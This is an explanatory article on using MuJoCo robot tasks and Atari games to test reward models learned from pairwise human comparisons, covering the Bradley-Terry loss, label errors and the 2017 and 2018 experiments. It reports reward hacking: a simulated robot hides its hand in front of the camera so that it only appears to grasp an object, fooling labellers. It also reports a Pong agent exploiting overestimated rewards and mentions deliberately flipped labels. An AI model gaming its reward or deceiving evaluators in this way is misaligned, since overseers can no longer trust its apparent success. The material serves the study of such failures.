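# MuJoCo and Atari as tests for reward models learned from preferences, and for attacks on them

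## What MuJoCo and Atari are, and how a reward model is learned from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that estimates how good an AI system's behaviour is. It learns from data about people's preferences, usually comparisons in which a person looks at two samples of behaviour and picks the better one. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The lack of a formula also makes a reward model's estimates hard to check.

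Researchers get around the problem by testing on tasks where a formula does exist. The two most common families of tasks are simulated robots in the physics program MuJoCo and video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Every task has a built-in score, the true reward. Experimenters hide that score from the reward model, which learns from comparisons alone, then use the score to grade the result. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used both families this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and later researchers have done the same, including those who study attacks that corrupt the comparisons.

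### Reinforcement learning

The MuJoCo and Atari tasks are test beds for reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each timestep the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image or a list of joint angles, and responds with an action, such as a joystick move or a set of motor forces. Ordinarily the environment then returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in practice it is a neural network. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it.

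Most training algorithms discount later rewards. Christiano and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step for Atari, so a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for 0.99^100, or about 0.37, of an immediate point. Published scores are normally undiscounted sums of rewards.

Reinforcement learning works best when someone can write the reward down. Christiano and colleagues gave two examples of tasks where this is hard, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the written reward with the output of a reward model and leaves the rest of the learning method unchanged.

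### MuJoCo and its robots

MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact", is a physics engine that Todorov, Erez and Tassa (2012) presented for model-based control, meaning control methods that plan with a mathematical model of the robot. It describes a robot by its joints instead of tracking every part separately through space, and it has its own algorithms for contact, such as when a foot strikes the floor. Given the current state and the forces at the joints, it computes the state a fraction of a second later.

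*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) dates MuJoCo's early use in deep reinforcement learning to 2015, when several groups trained simple simulated bodies to move. A year later OpenAI included a set of MuJoCo tasks in Gym, a library that gives every environment the same programming interface. Gym is no longer maintained, but the Farama Foundation maintains its successor, Gymnasium. The foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run.

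Hopper is a useful example because it is small and often used to test reward models. The robot has one leg, and three hinges connect its torso, thigh, lower leg and foot. It moves in two dimensions, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. The task is to hop to the right.

According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the agent in the current version observes 11 numbers. Five are positions: the torso's height and angle, and the angles of the three hinges. The other six are velocities: the torso's forward and vertical speed, and the speed at which the torso and each hinge rotate. The agent does not observe how far the robot has travelled. It chooses a torque (turning force) between −1 and 1 for each hinge. Each choice lasts for four simulator ticks of 0.002 seconds, so a timestep covers 0.008 seconds.

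The true reward for one timestep has three terms:

$$r = \underbrace{1}_{\text{healthy}} + \underbrace{\frac{x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}}}{0.008}}_{\text{forward speed}} - \underbrace{0.001\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2)}_{\text{control cost}}$$

The robot earns the healthy reward of 1 on every step that it stays up, meaning that its torso is higher than 0.7 metres and leans less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction. The other readings must also stay within 100 in size. The middle term is the torso's forward speed in metres per second, which is negative if the robot moves backwards. The last term is a small penalty for large torques, where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the three control numbers. The episode ends as soon as the robot stops being healthy, or after 1,000 steps, which is 8 seconds of simulated time.

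If the robot moves at 2 metres per second with every torque at one half, its reward is 1 for staying up plus 2 for speed, minus a control cost of 0.001 × 0.75, which comes to 2.99925. The control cost hardly matters. Even with full torque on every hinge for a whole episode, it would total 3 points, whereas the Farama Foundation's threshold for the task is a return of 3,800. To reach that threshold, a robot that stays up throughout needs an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second.

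A Hopper robot that stands still for the full episode scores about 1,000, more than a quarter of the threshold, so a middling return can come from a reward model that rewards staying upright but has learned nothing about moving. The Hopper reward is also easy to learn. Forward speed is one of the 11 numbers the agent observes, so a reward model has to do little more than find that number and add a bonus for being upright. Christiano and colleagues noted that the rewards in the Gym robot tasks are all second-degree polynomials of the inputs, and that a simpler method would have been enough if they had cared only about these tasks. Success on Hopper is therefore modest evidence that a method can learn rewards that are harder to compute from the observations.

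Three more robots appear often in this literature. Walker2d is Hopper with a second leg, and it has to walk to the right. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged robot that has to run as fast as it can. Reacher is an arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip close to a randomly placed target. The table compares them with Hopper, using figures from the Farama Foundation's pages *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah* and *Reacher*. In the reward column, *v* is forward speed, *d* is the distance from fingertip to target, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torques.

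| Task | Numbers observed | Torques | True reward per step | When the episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | On a fall, or after 1,000 steps |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | On a fall, or after 1,000 steps |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | v − 0.1‖a‖² | After 1,000 steps |
| Reacher | 10 | 2 | −d − 0.1‖a‖² | After 50 steps |

HalfCheetah has no bonus for staying upright and no early ending, so a robot that stands still scores zero. This makes the return a clearer measure of whether the agent has learned to run. Reacher's reward is never positive, and the best possible return is close to zero.

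Returns on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Reacher have no common scale, so a 3,800 on Hopper can't be compared directly with a −4 on Reacher. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a second collection of MuJoCo tasks, partly to fix that kind of problem. Its tasks share a standard structure and have rewards that are easy to interpret. The reward is at most 1 per step and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so every return falls between 0 and 1,000. The suite has its own Hopper, Walker and Cheetah. These robots look like the ones in Gymnasium, but a Hopper score measures something different in each collection.

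### Atari and the Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), usually shortened to ALE, made Atari games available for machine learning by connecting a learning agent to an emulator, a program that imitates the old console. Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling wanted a test of general ability, and Atari suited them because it has hundreds of different games, all designed to challenge human players.

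An Atari agent observes what a player would see. Farama Foundation's *Environments* page describes the screen as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 100,800 numbers, compared with 11 for Hopper. An agent can also read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead. There are 18 possible actions: do nothing, press fire, push the joystick in one of eight directions, or push and fire together. Most games use fewer. The reward at each step is the change in the game's score.

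Researchers rarely feed the raw screen to an agent. Christiano and colleagues followed what was already standard practice:

- The agent chooses an action once every four frames and the emulator repeats it in between. This is frame skipping, and it leaves about 15 decisions per second.
- The program shrinks each image to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four. A single still image of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, but four in a row do.
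- Each episode begins with a random number of idle moves, up to 30.
- Any reward above 1 becomes 1, and any below −1 becomes −1.

Reward clipping, the last of these steps, changes the task slightly. In Breakout, a brick's value depends on its colour, but after clipping every brick is worth the same to the learner.

The later tests use Atari games such as *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Qbert*, each described by the Farama Foundation on a page of that name. Pong is table tennis against the computer. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball gets past its own. In Breakout the agent has five lives and scores by bouncing a ball into a wall of bricks. In Qbert the agent controls a character that hops around a pyramid, scoring for each cube it changes to the right colour and for defeating the creatures that chase it.

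These scores do not always match what a person would call good play. In their written guide for people comparing Breakout clips, Christiano and colleagues said not to let the ball fall off the bottom of the screen. Losing the ball costs a life but no points, so the agent loses only the points it might have earned later. Their Qbert guide likewise described jumping off the side as "very bad", although points in that game come only from good moves. A person who follows such a guide faithfully will therefore sometimes judge a clip of one or two seconds differently from the true reward, even though neither is wrong.

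Atari games also have a weakness as tests. They are entirely deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same result, and an agent can reach a top score by replaying a memorised sequence of moves without looking at the screen. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reviewed how researchers were using the games, found that their evaluation methods had come to differ widely, and set out best practices. The current default settings follow these practices and include "sticky actions", which means that one time in four the emulator ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous move, so a memorised sequence soon fails.

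### How far agents have come, and which versions are in use

Current methods can largely solve both suites when trained on the true reward. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, which announced the latest version of the robot tasks, reports that two widely used algorithms, TD3 and SAC, can solve even the hardest of them. It also notes that the robot designs date from around 2012 and do not resemble real machines. On Atari, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual test set in 2020.

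This is mostly an advantage for testing reward models. If an agent can reliably master Hopper with the true reward, a poor result with a learned reward is probably due to the reward model rather than the difficulty of the task. The drawback is that experiments on either suite can't show much about reward models for tasks at the edge of what AI systems can do.

Researchers still use the robots heavily. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (June 2026) tests its training method on the DeepMind Control Suite and on 20 tasks from MuJoCo Playground, a newer collection that runs on graphics processors and includes rebuilt versions of the Control Suite tasks. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog*, the developers officially released MuJoCo Warp, a version for graphics processors, in February 2026 and version 3.11.0 of the main engine in July. For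 Atari, Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* list an April 2025 release that built frame skipping, stacking and resizing into a fast module for running many games in parallel, and a May 2026 release that extended the module's support for graphics processors.

The MuJoCo tasks have numbered versions, which differ slightly in physics and reward. The Farama Foundation recommends v5 and keeps v4 so that people can reproduce older results. It moved v2 and v3, which depend on an older link to the simulator, into a separate package. In versions 2 to 4, Walker2d's left foot gripped the floor about twice as hard as its right, while v5 gives both feet the same grip. Before v5, Hopper and Walker2d also gave the healthy reward on steps when the robot was not healthy.

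Atari results also depend on the version of the environment. Each game now has two standard versions. The one with "NoFrameskip-v4" in its name has no sticky actions and leaves frame skipping to the researcher, while v5 skips four frames and has sticky actions switched on. The Farama Foundation warns that sticky actions can lower an agent's score, so two training curves can be compared fairly only if the settings match. Anyone comparing a 2017 result on Breakout with one from 2026 should check the versions before drawing conclusions about the reward models.

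### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nearly all the tests in this field share a recipe that Christiano and colleagues laid out. It starts with a trajectory segment, a short run of observations and actions:

$$\sigma = \big((o_0, a_0), (o_1, a_1), \ldots, (o_{k-1}, a_{k-1})\big)$$

In their experiments, a segment lasted one to two seconds, which was 25 timesteps on Atari and 15 to 60 on the robots, depending on the task. Three processes run side by side. The agent acts in the environment and adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward. The program picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person as video clips. The program also updates the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

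The person can answer that the left clip is better, that the right clip is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell. The program discards the pairs the person couldn't compare and stores the other answers as preference labels. Each label consists of two weights, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$, which are (1, 0) if the person chose the first segment, (0, 1) if the person chose the second, and (½, ½) for a tie.

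The reward model gives a number $\hat r(o, a)$ for a single timestep, but the label is about a whole clip. What connects them is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. The program adds up the predicted rewards in each segment and turns the two totals into a probability:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

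The left-hand side is the predicted probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2. Dividing top and bottom by the first exponential gives $1/(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is segment 1's total predicted reward minus segment 2's. The probability therefore depends only on this difference. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other, and a difference of 1 in total predicted reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

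Training adjusts the network to make the actual labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what the person chose:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \big[\, \mu(1) \log p + \mu(2) \log (1 - p) \,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers segment 1, which leaves $1 - p$ for segment 2. The sum runs over all stored comparisons, and the logarithm is the natural one.

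If the reward model gives the first segment of a pair a total of 2 and the second a total of 1, the difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the label agrees, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If someone has flipped the label, by accident or on purpose, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, because the model gave that answer a probability of only 27%.

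The flipped label also produces a larger gradient. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the difference $d$ is the probability the model gave to the answer the person did not choose. This is 0.27 for the correct label, which pushes the two totals further apart, and 0.73 in the opposite direction for the flipped label. In this example, one wrong label cancels the effect of nearly three correct ones, and the ratio rises as the model becomes more confident. The next table shows how the loss changes with $d$. Its last column includes a correction made by Christiano and colleagues, explained below.

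| Difference in total reward | Predicted preference for the higher segment | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label is flipped | Flipped, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 5.01 | 2.88 |

People sometimes mislabel obvious comparisons because they press the wrong key or look away. The plain Bradley-Terry rule gives such mistakes almost no probability, so they produce large losses. If the predicted total rewards of two clips differ by 5 and the label favors the lower one, the loss is about 5, and it grows in step with the difference. A few careless answers about obvious pairs could dominate training. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of any answer from dropping below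 5% and the loss on a single label from exceeding about 3.

A reward model can tolerate a fair number of random labelling errors. If a pair has many labels, some of them flipped, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability that the first segment is better matches the share of labels that favour it. With 10% of the labels wrong, the best fit puts the segments' total predicted rewards 2.2 apart. With 27% wrong, the gap shrinks to 1. The order of the two segments reverses only if more than half of the labels are wrong. This tolerance depends on errors falling evenly across the labels for a given pair, and it doesn't extend to errors that cluster on particular kinds of behaviour.

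The formula leaves several things undetermined, including any constant added to the reward at every timestep. When the two segments have the same length, such a constant raises both totals equally, so the labels cannot determine it. This matters on Hopper, where the healthy reward is a constant bonus per step. When a fall ends the episode, a larger bonus makes staying up more valuable relative to speed. Christiano and colleagues set the constant by shifting the predicted rewards to an average of zero, and they also rescaled the rewards to a fixed spread before passing them to the agent.

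The scale of the rewards is also a problem if the labels contain no errors. Once the network ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its rewards always lowers the loss, so the formula puts no limit on their size. The researchers limited their growth with regularisation, a penalty on large network weights.

Each label applies to a whole clip, and the loss pushes the predicted reward of every timestep in it by the same amount. If a Pong clip shows 24 dull steps and one winning shot, a single comparison cannot separate the shot from the rest. The network has to learn the difference from many clips, including some with dull steps and no shot. This is easier when the input is 11 numbers than when it is four stacked images. Christiano and colleagues used a small network with two layers of 64 units for the robots, and one with four image-processing layers followed by a layer of 64 units for Atari.

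### Grading a reward model

Because these tasks have a true reward, an experimenter can state exactly which labels are correct. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a set of preferences if the preferred segment always has the higher total under that function. A short program, called a simulated teacher, can therefore replace the person and answer every comparison from the true reward. Most of the tests that followed the 2017 experiments use one. Experimenters then use the same true reward to grade the outcome.

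Researchers evaluate a reward model in three ways. They train an agent on it and measure the agent's return under the true reward, often alongside the return of an agent trained on the true reward. They measure its pair accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that it predicts correctly. They also compare its outputs directly with those of the true reward, without training an agent.

A reward model can do well on one of the three grades and badly on another. If a reward model for Hopper rewards staying upright and ignores speed, its agent will stand still and earn a true reward of about 1,000, when 3,800 or more is possible. The model's pair accuracy may still look excellent if the held-out clips come from untrained robots, which differ mainly in whether they topple. On pairs of clips where both robots stay up but one hops faster, it would do no better than chance.

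## The 2017 experiments with human comparisons

Christiano and colleagues evaluated their reward models by the return of the agents trained on them. They compared each agent trained on human preferences with one trained directly on the true reward and one trained on a reward model whose labels came from a simulated teacher. The difference in return between the latter two measures how much is lost by learning from comparisons instead of the true reward. The difference between the agents trained with simulated and human labels measures how much is lost by relying on human judgement.

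Riad Akrour and colleagues had already taught agents through comparisons in 2012 and 2014, but on problems small enough to describe with a few hand-written features, and they had asked for comparisons of whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues wanted to reach tasks that take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their Atari agents each trained for 50 million timesteps, which at 15 decisions a second is about 926 hours of play, too much for anyone to score in full. The paper's anonymous reviewers disagreed about how much it added. One saw a trivial extension of earlier methods, while another expected the paper to get a lot of attention, which it did.

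### The training loop

The three processes run at once, so the agent's reward function keeps changing while it learns. The researchers therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly towards actions that turned out better than expected and had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. They used A2C (advantage actor-critic) for Atari and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) for the robots, with standard settings except for TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. Without a large enough bonus, a robot might settle on one way of moving before the reward model had learned anything useful.

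Labels arrived fastest at the start. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons showed an untrained agent moving at random. The first 500 Atari comparisons did too, and the reward model trained on them for 200 passes before the agent began to learn, because an agent that starts out on a meaningless reward may never recover. The labelling rate then fell in proportion to 5,000,000/(T + 5,000,000), where T is the number of frames so far, so it halved after 5 million frames and reached a tenth of its initial value after 45 million. The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that clips of the agent's current play carried enough weight. The 5,500 comparisons, each of two 25-step clips, cover 275,000 timesteps, or about 0.55% of the agent's training.

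The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random sample of the labels, in which some labels appear twice and others not at all. The program rescales each network's predictions separately and then averages them. For each network, it also holds back 1/e of the data (about 37%) and adjusts the regularisation to keep the loss on the held-back data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

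The program also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips people compare. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, computes each network's probability that the first clip wins, and keeps the pairs on which the three probabilities vary most. A pair with predictions of 90%, 50% and 10% is a stronger candidate than one with three predictions of 50%, because in the second case the networks agree that the clips are about equally good. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation and wrote that, ideally, the program would choose each question by how useful its answer was likely to be.

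The last addition is the 10% allowance for random answers. A random answer favours each clip half the time, so the corrected probability is

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

The correction lowers the predicted preference from 73% to 71% in the earlier example, where one clip has a total of 2 and the other 1. The effect is much larger on obvious pairs. When the totals differ by 5, one flipped label pulls on the reward model as hard as 148 correct ones under the plain rule, and as hard as 17 with the correction.

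### Taking the hints out of the tasks

The standard versions of these tasks still contain clues about the goal when the true reward is hidden. An agent could do well by following those clues even if its reward model had learned nothing, so the researchers changed the tasks before testing.

Early endings were the most important way the environment could reveal the task to the agent. In the standard Hopper task, the episode stops when the robot falls. If an untrained reward model happens to give +1 at every timestep, a robot that falls after 50 steps collects 50 and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 1,000, so the agent learns to balance without any labels. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings from the robot tasks and instead added a penalty to the true reward for leaving the healthy range, which the reward model had to learn. When every episode has the same length, adding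 a constant to the reward raises all returns equally and favours no behaviour. Fixed-length episodes therefore also remove most of the difficulty with the constant that the Bradley-Terry formula leaves undetermined.

The 2017 Atari experiments withheld the signals for losing a life and for the end of a game, so the agent experienced one continuous episode. The simulated teacher counted a penalty when a game ended, except in Pong. The paper gives no reason for the exception, but a game of Pong can end in a win, which the penalty would punish.

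The torque penalties were also a problem, because a person watching a video can't see motor forces. Keeping the penalties would have graded people on something they couldn't see but the simulated teacher computed exactly. On Hopper the penalty is tiny, but on HalfCheetah it can reach 0.6 per step, or 600 points over an episode, which is enough to distort a comparison between human and simulated labels. The researchers dropped it from all the robot tasks. Because of this change and the new penalty for falling, the true reward differs slightly from the one in Gym, and the 2017 scores are not directly comparable with later Gymnasium scores.

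Atari games show the score on the screen, and the true reward is the change in that score. A reward model that looks at four successive frames could therefore learn to read the digits and ignore the rest of the game. It would then match the true reward almost perfectly, but the experiment would not show whether comparisons can teach a network what good play looks like. To prevent this, the researchers covered the score with a black patch in all seven games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game.

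### The people who gave the labels

Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm provided most of the labels. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and a full experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

The contractors followed a guide that defined good behaviour. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right and to break near-ties by height. For Reacher, the arm's tip should be as close as possible to the target, and a steady medium distance was better than alternating between near and far. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before labelling it. They were also told to judge only what happened in the clip, regardless of how the agent had got into that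 situation, because the two clips almost never started from the same situation.

These rules paraphrase the true reward, so the experiment tests whether people can pass on a known goal by comparing clips and whether a network can recover it from their answers. It doesn't test whether people would agree on a goal without being given one, a situation closer to rating a chatbot's answers.

### Results on the robots

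The eight MuJoCo tasks were Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah, Ant, Reacher and two that involved balancing a pendulum on a cart. For each task, the researchers compared training on 700 human labels with training on 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated labels, and with ordinary training on the true reward.

On all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 labels performed about as well on average as agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, which is odd because the simulated labels only summarize that reward. One reviewer thought that such agents should do strictly worse and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

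Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was better "shaped" than the true reward, meaning that it gave more credit for steps towards a goal, which makes learning by trial and error easier. The Bradley-Terry loss could plausibly have this effect, since it spreads credit over a whole clip and so rewards whatever tends to come just before success. An independent reproduction by the programmer Rahtz offers some support. The notes that accompany its code, *learning from human preferences*, describe a Pong reward model trained only on simulated labels. It seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game gives none for that. In their conference version, Christiano and colleagues added two other possible explanations, the scale of the rewards and the entropy bonus. They ran no experiment to separate the three, and they did not compare the learned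 reward with the true one directly, although a reviewer had asked how closely the two matched.

Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did clearly better. The labeling guide for Ant ranked standing upright above speed. Gym's reward for Ant also includes a bonus for staying upright, but a less useful one. The guide's rule probably explains the better result, since a simulated teacher with the same rule might have done just as well.

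The evidence on human labels is limited. On the robot tasks, each curve for simulated labels or true-reward training averages five runs, while each human-label curve shows a single run. One of the researchers labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, so only six robot tasks used outside labellers. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor did not follow the usual labelling schedule.

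Single runs can be very misleading. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes rerunning a job that had worked on the reproduction's simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square. With the same settings, only one run in three succeeded. The code and task differed from those in the 2017 experiments, but the result suggests caution about concluding "half as efficient" from one curve.

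Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) later measured the difference between human and simulated labels more carefully in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They had 50 people label each pair and used the majority answer. They trained agents to make the DeepMind Control Suite's Walker robot stand, walk and run, using 1,000 labels over ten rounds, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. The table gives each agent's return as a share of what an agent trained on the true reward earned at the same stage.

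| Task | First round, human | First round, simulated | After last round, human | After last round, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human labels led to better performance at first, when the robot was flailing and the clips looked mostly random. Simulated labels worked better once the behaviour was nearly right and the remaining differences were hard to see. The high early figures for Run mean little, because the agent trained on the true reward had barely started learning by then. In the rounds between the first and last, the two kinds of label led to almost the same performance, even where they often disagreed about individual pairs. These results are decent support for using simulated teachers to develop methods, but weaker support for assuming that a method's final score will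 hold up with human labels. Researchers later built simulated teachers with deliberate errors to narrow the gap between simulated and human labels.

### Results on Atari

The researchers used seven games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. People gave 5,500 labels per game. Christiano and colleagues give two accounts of the number of simulated labels. They introduce the Atari results with 350, 700 and 1,400, the figures for the robots, but then discuss how well agents did "with only 3,300 such labels". The second account is almost certainly right, because they also write that human labels often did as well as 40% fewer simulated labels, and 40% fewer than 5,500 is 3,300. The sentence with the lower figures looks as if it was carried over from the robot experiments.

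The next table compares agents that learned from simulated labels with agents that learned from the true reward.

| Game | Result with simulated labels |
|---|---|
| BeamRider | Equal to true-reward training or close to it, even with 3,300 labels |
| Pong | Equal to true-reward training or close to it, even with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest | Near true-reward training in the end, but slower |
| Qbert | Near true-reward training in the end, but slower |
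| Space Invaders | Never equal, though the agent often clears the first level |
| Breakout | Never equal; the agent scores 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Poor, as is true-reward training with the same algorithm |

On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues attributed the shortfall to labelling mistakes, different standards among contractors on the same run, and uneven working hours. If contractors answer many questions in one burst, the labels are concentrated on whatever the agent was doing at the time.

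Human labels did much worse on Qbert, where the agent never got past the first level. The researchers suspected this was because short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter than the paper in their DeepMind post *Learning through human feedback*, writing that the system "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout.

On Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons outscored the one trained on the true reward. The player has to overtake other cars, which an agent steering at random almost never does, so the true reward gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards overtaking, so the agent was rewarded for that progress long before it could pass a car. Its final score was comparable to that of DQN, a different algorithm that does better on this game.

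The experiments grade agents by the true reward, but on both Ant and Enduro an agent scored higher by learning from labels that departed from it. Low agreement between a person's labels and the true reward is therefore weak evidence that the labels are bad.

### Behaviour with no true reward

The method was meant to teach behaviors that nobody had written a reward for, and the best-known example is a backflip. One of the researchers watched pairs of Hopper clips and chose whichever looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the move. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent had meanwhile gained about 70 hours of simulated experience.

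For comparison, the OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. In the notation of the Hopper task it is

$$r = -\omega\,\big(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,(a_1\dot\theta_1 + a_2\dot\theta_2 + a_3\dot\theta_3) - 0.05\,v\big)$$

where $\omega$ is the torso's rotation speed, $h$ its height, $v$ its forward speed, and $a_i$ and $\dot\theta_i$ the torque and rotation speed of each hinge. The formula pays for backward rotation, and pays more if the robot is high up, pushing hard with its joints and drifting backwards. It works, but in their judgement the flip was much less elegant than the one that came from comparisons.

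Without a true reward, the researchers had no number to support that judgement. They could only describe the goal in words, watch the result and publish the videos. The same was true of their other two demonstrations, a HalfCheetah that runs on one leg (800 comparisons) and an Enduro car that stays level with the traffic (about 1,300). The car kept pace for much of the episode but had trouble when the background changed. In all three cases the people who judged the result had also given the labels, so a mistaken idea of the goal or a misleading camera angle would have affected both the labels and the judgement.

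OpenAI described a trick of this kind, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The labellers approved of this behaviour, and the reward model learned to reward it. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. Tests that rely on a simulated teacher leave out this kind of failure, because the teacher computes its answers from the true reward and not from how the scene looks.

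### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced components of their method one at a time to see which ones mattered. They used simulated labels throughout, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and averaged the results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari.

Choosing pairs of clips by how much the networks disagreed about them did not clearly help, and on some tasks the agent did worse than with random pairs. Rahtz's early experiments with the reproduction gave similar results. Its final version used random pairs, a single network and a constant labelling rate, and it still learned Pong from simulated labels and learned to keep level with other cars in Enduro from human ones. Rahtz guessed that the networks disagree most about strange clips, so choosing by disagreement leads to too many questions about rare situations.

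Rahtz also left out the 10% correction, unable to see how it would affect the gradients. The flipped-label example above shows that it does, but tests on two games with fairly clean labels would not show much difference.

In another variant, the simulated teacher gave each clip's exact total reward instead of a comparison, and the network learned to predict that number. The totals contain strictly more information than comparisons, but training on them worked much worse on the robots. Reward sizes vary a lot on these tasks, which makes the totals hard to fit, and a comparison avoids this problem by recording only which total is larger. On Atari, where clipping had already reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

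Christiano and colleagues found that, on the simulated robots, they would have needed far more comparisons to get the same result with single frames as with clips. A longer clip gives the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to answer. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, their time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true, which were one to two seconds long.

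Collecting all the labels at the beginning of training sometimes produced a Pong agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any. It returned the ball in rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Early Pong clips mostly show a beginner missing the ball, so the labels contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little about how to score. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no label covers. Leike and colleagues explained that the reward model's estimates for these situations can be too high, which leads the agent to seek them out. In this case, the reward model assigned a higher reward to a rally than to winning or losing the point.

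An endless rally in Pong earns a true reward of zero, in a game where scores run from −21 to 21. On a chart of returns, the agent would look halfway to mastering the game, and only someone watching the video could see that it had stopped trying to score. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. A year later, a follow-up study on Atari froze trained reward models to see how agents would exploit them.

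Rahtz's reproduction had a related problem with the other common measure, pair accuracy. Training runs failed for a couple of months because the program normalised rewards and pixel data incorrectly, but the reward model's accuracy on comparisons was fine throughout. Later, fixing a bug in the network's dropout (a technique that switches off random units during training) broke training completely, but the accuracy looked exactly the same.

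## Atari in 2018: inspecting the reward model and watching it being exploited

Christiano and colleagues (2017) evaluated their agents but did not check how closely a reward model matched the true reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues compared the two in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They also trained new agents on finished reward models to see whether the agents would exploit them. Three of the six researchers had worked on the 2017 experiments.

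### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

The 2017 agents began by moving at random. In a game where points are rare, random play almost never earns any, so the labeller has to choose between clips in which nothing useful happens. Comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. To help with both problems, in 2018 an expert game tester first played three to nine episodes of each game as demonstrations.

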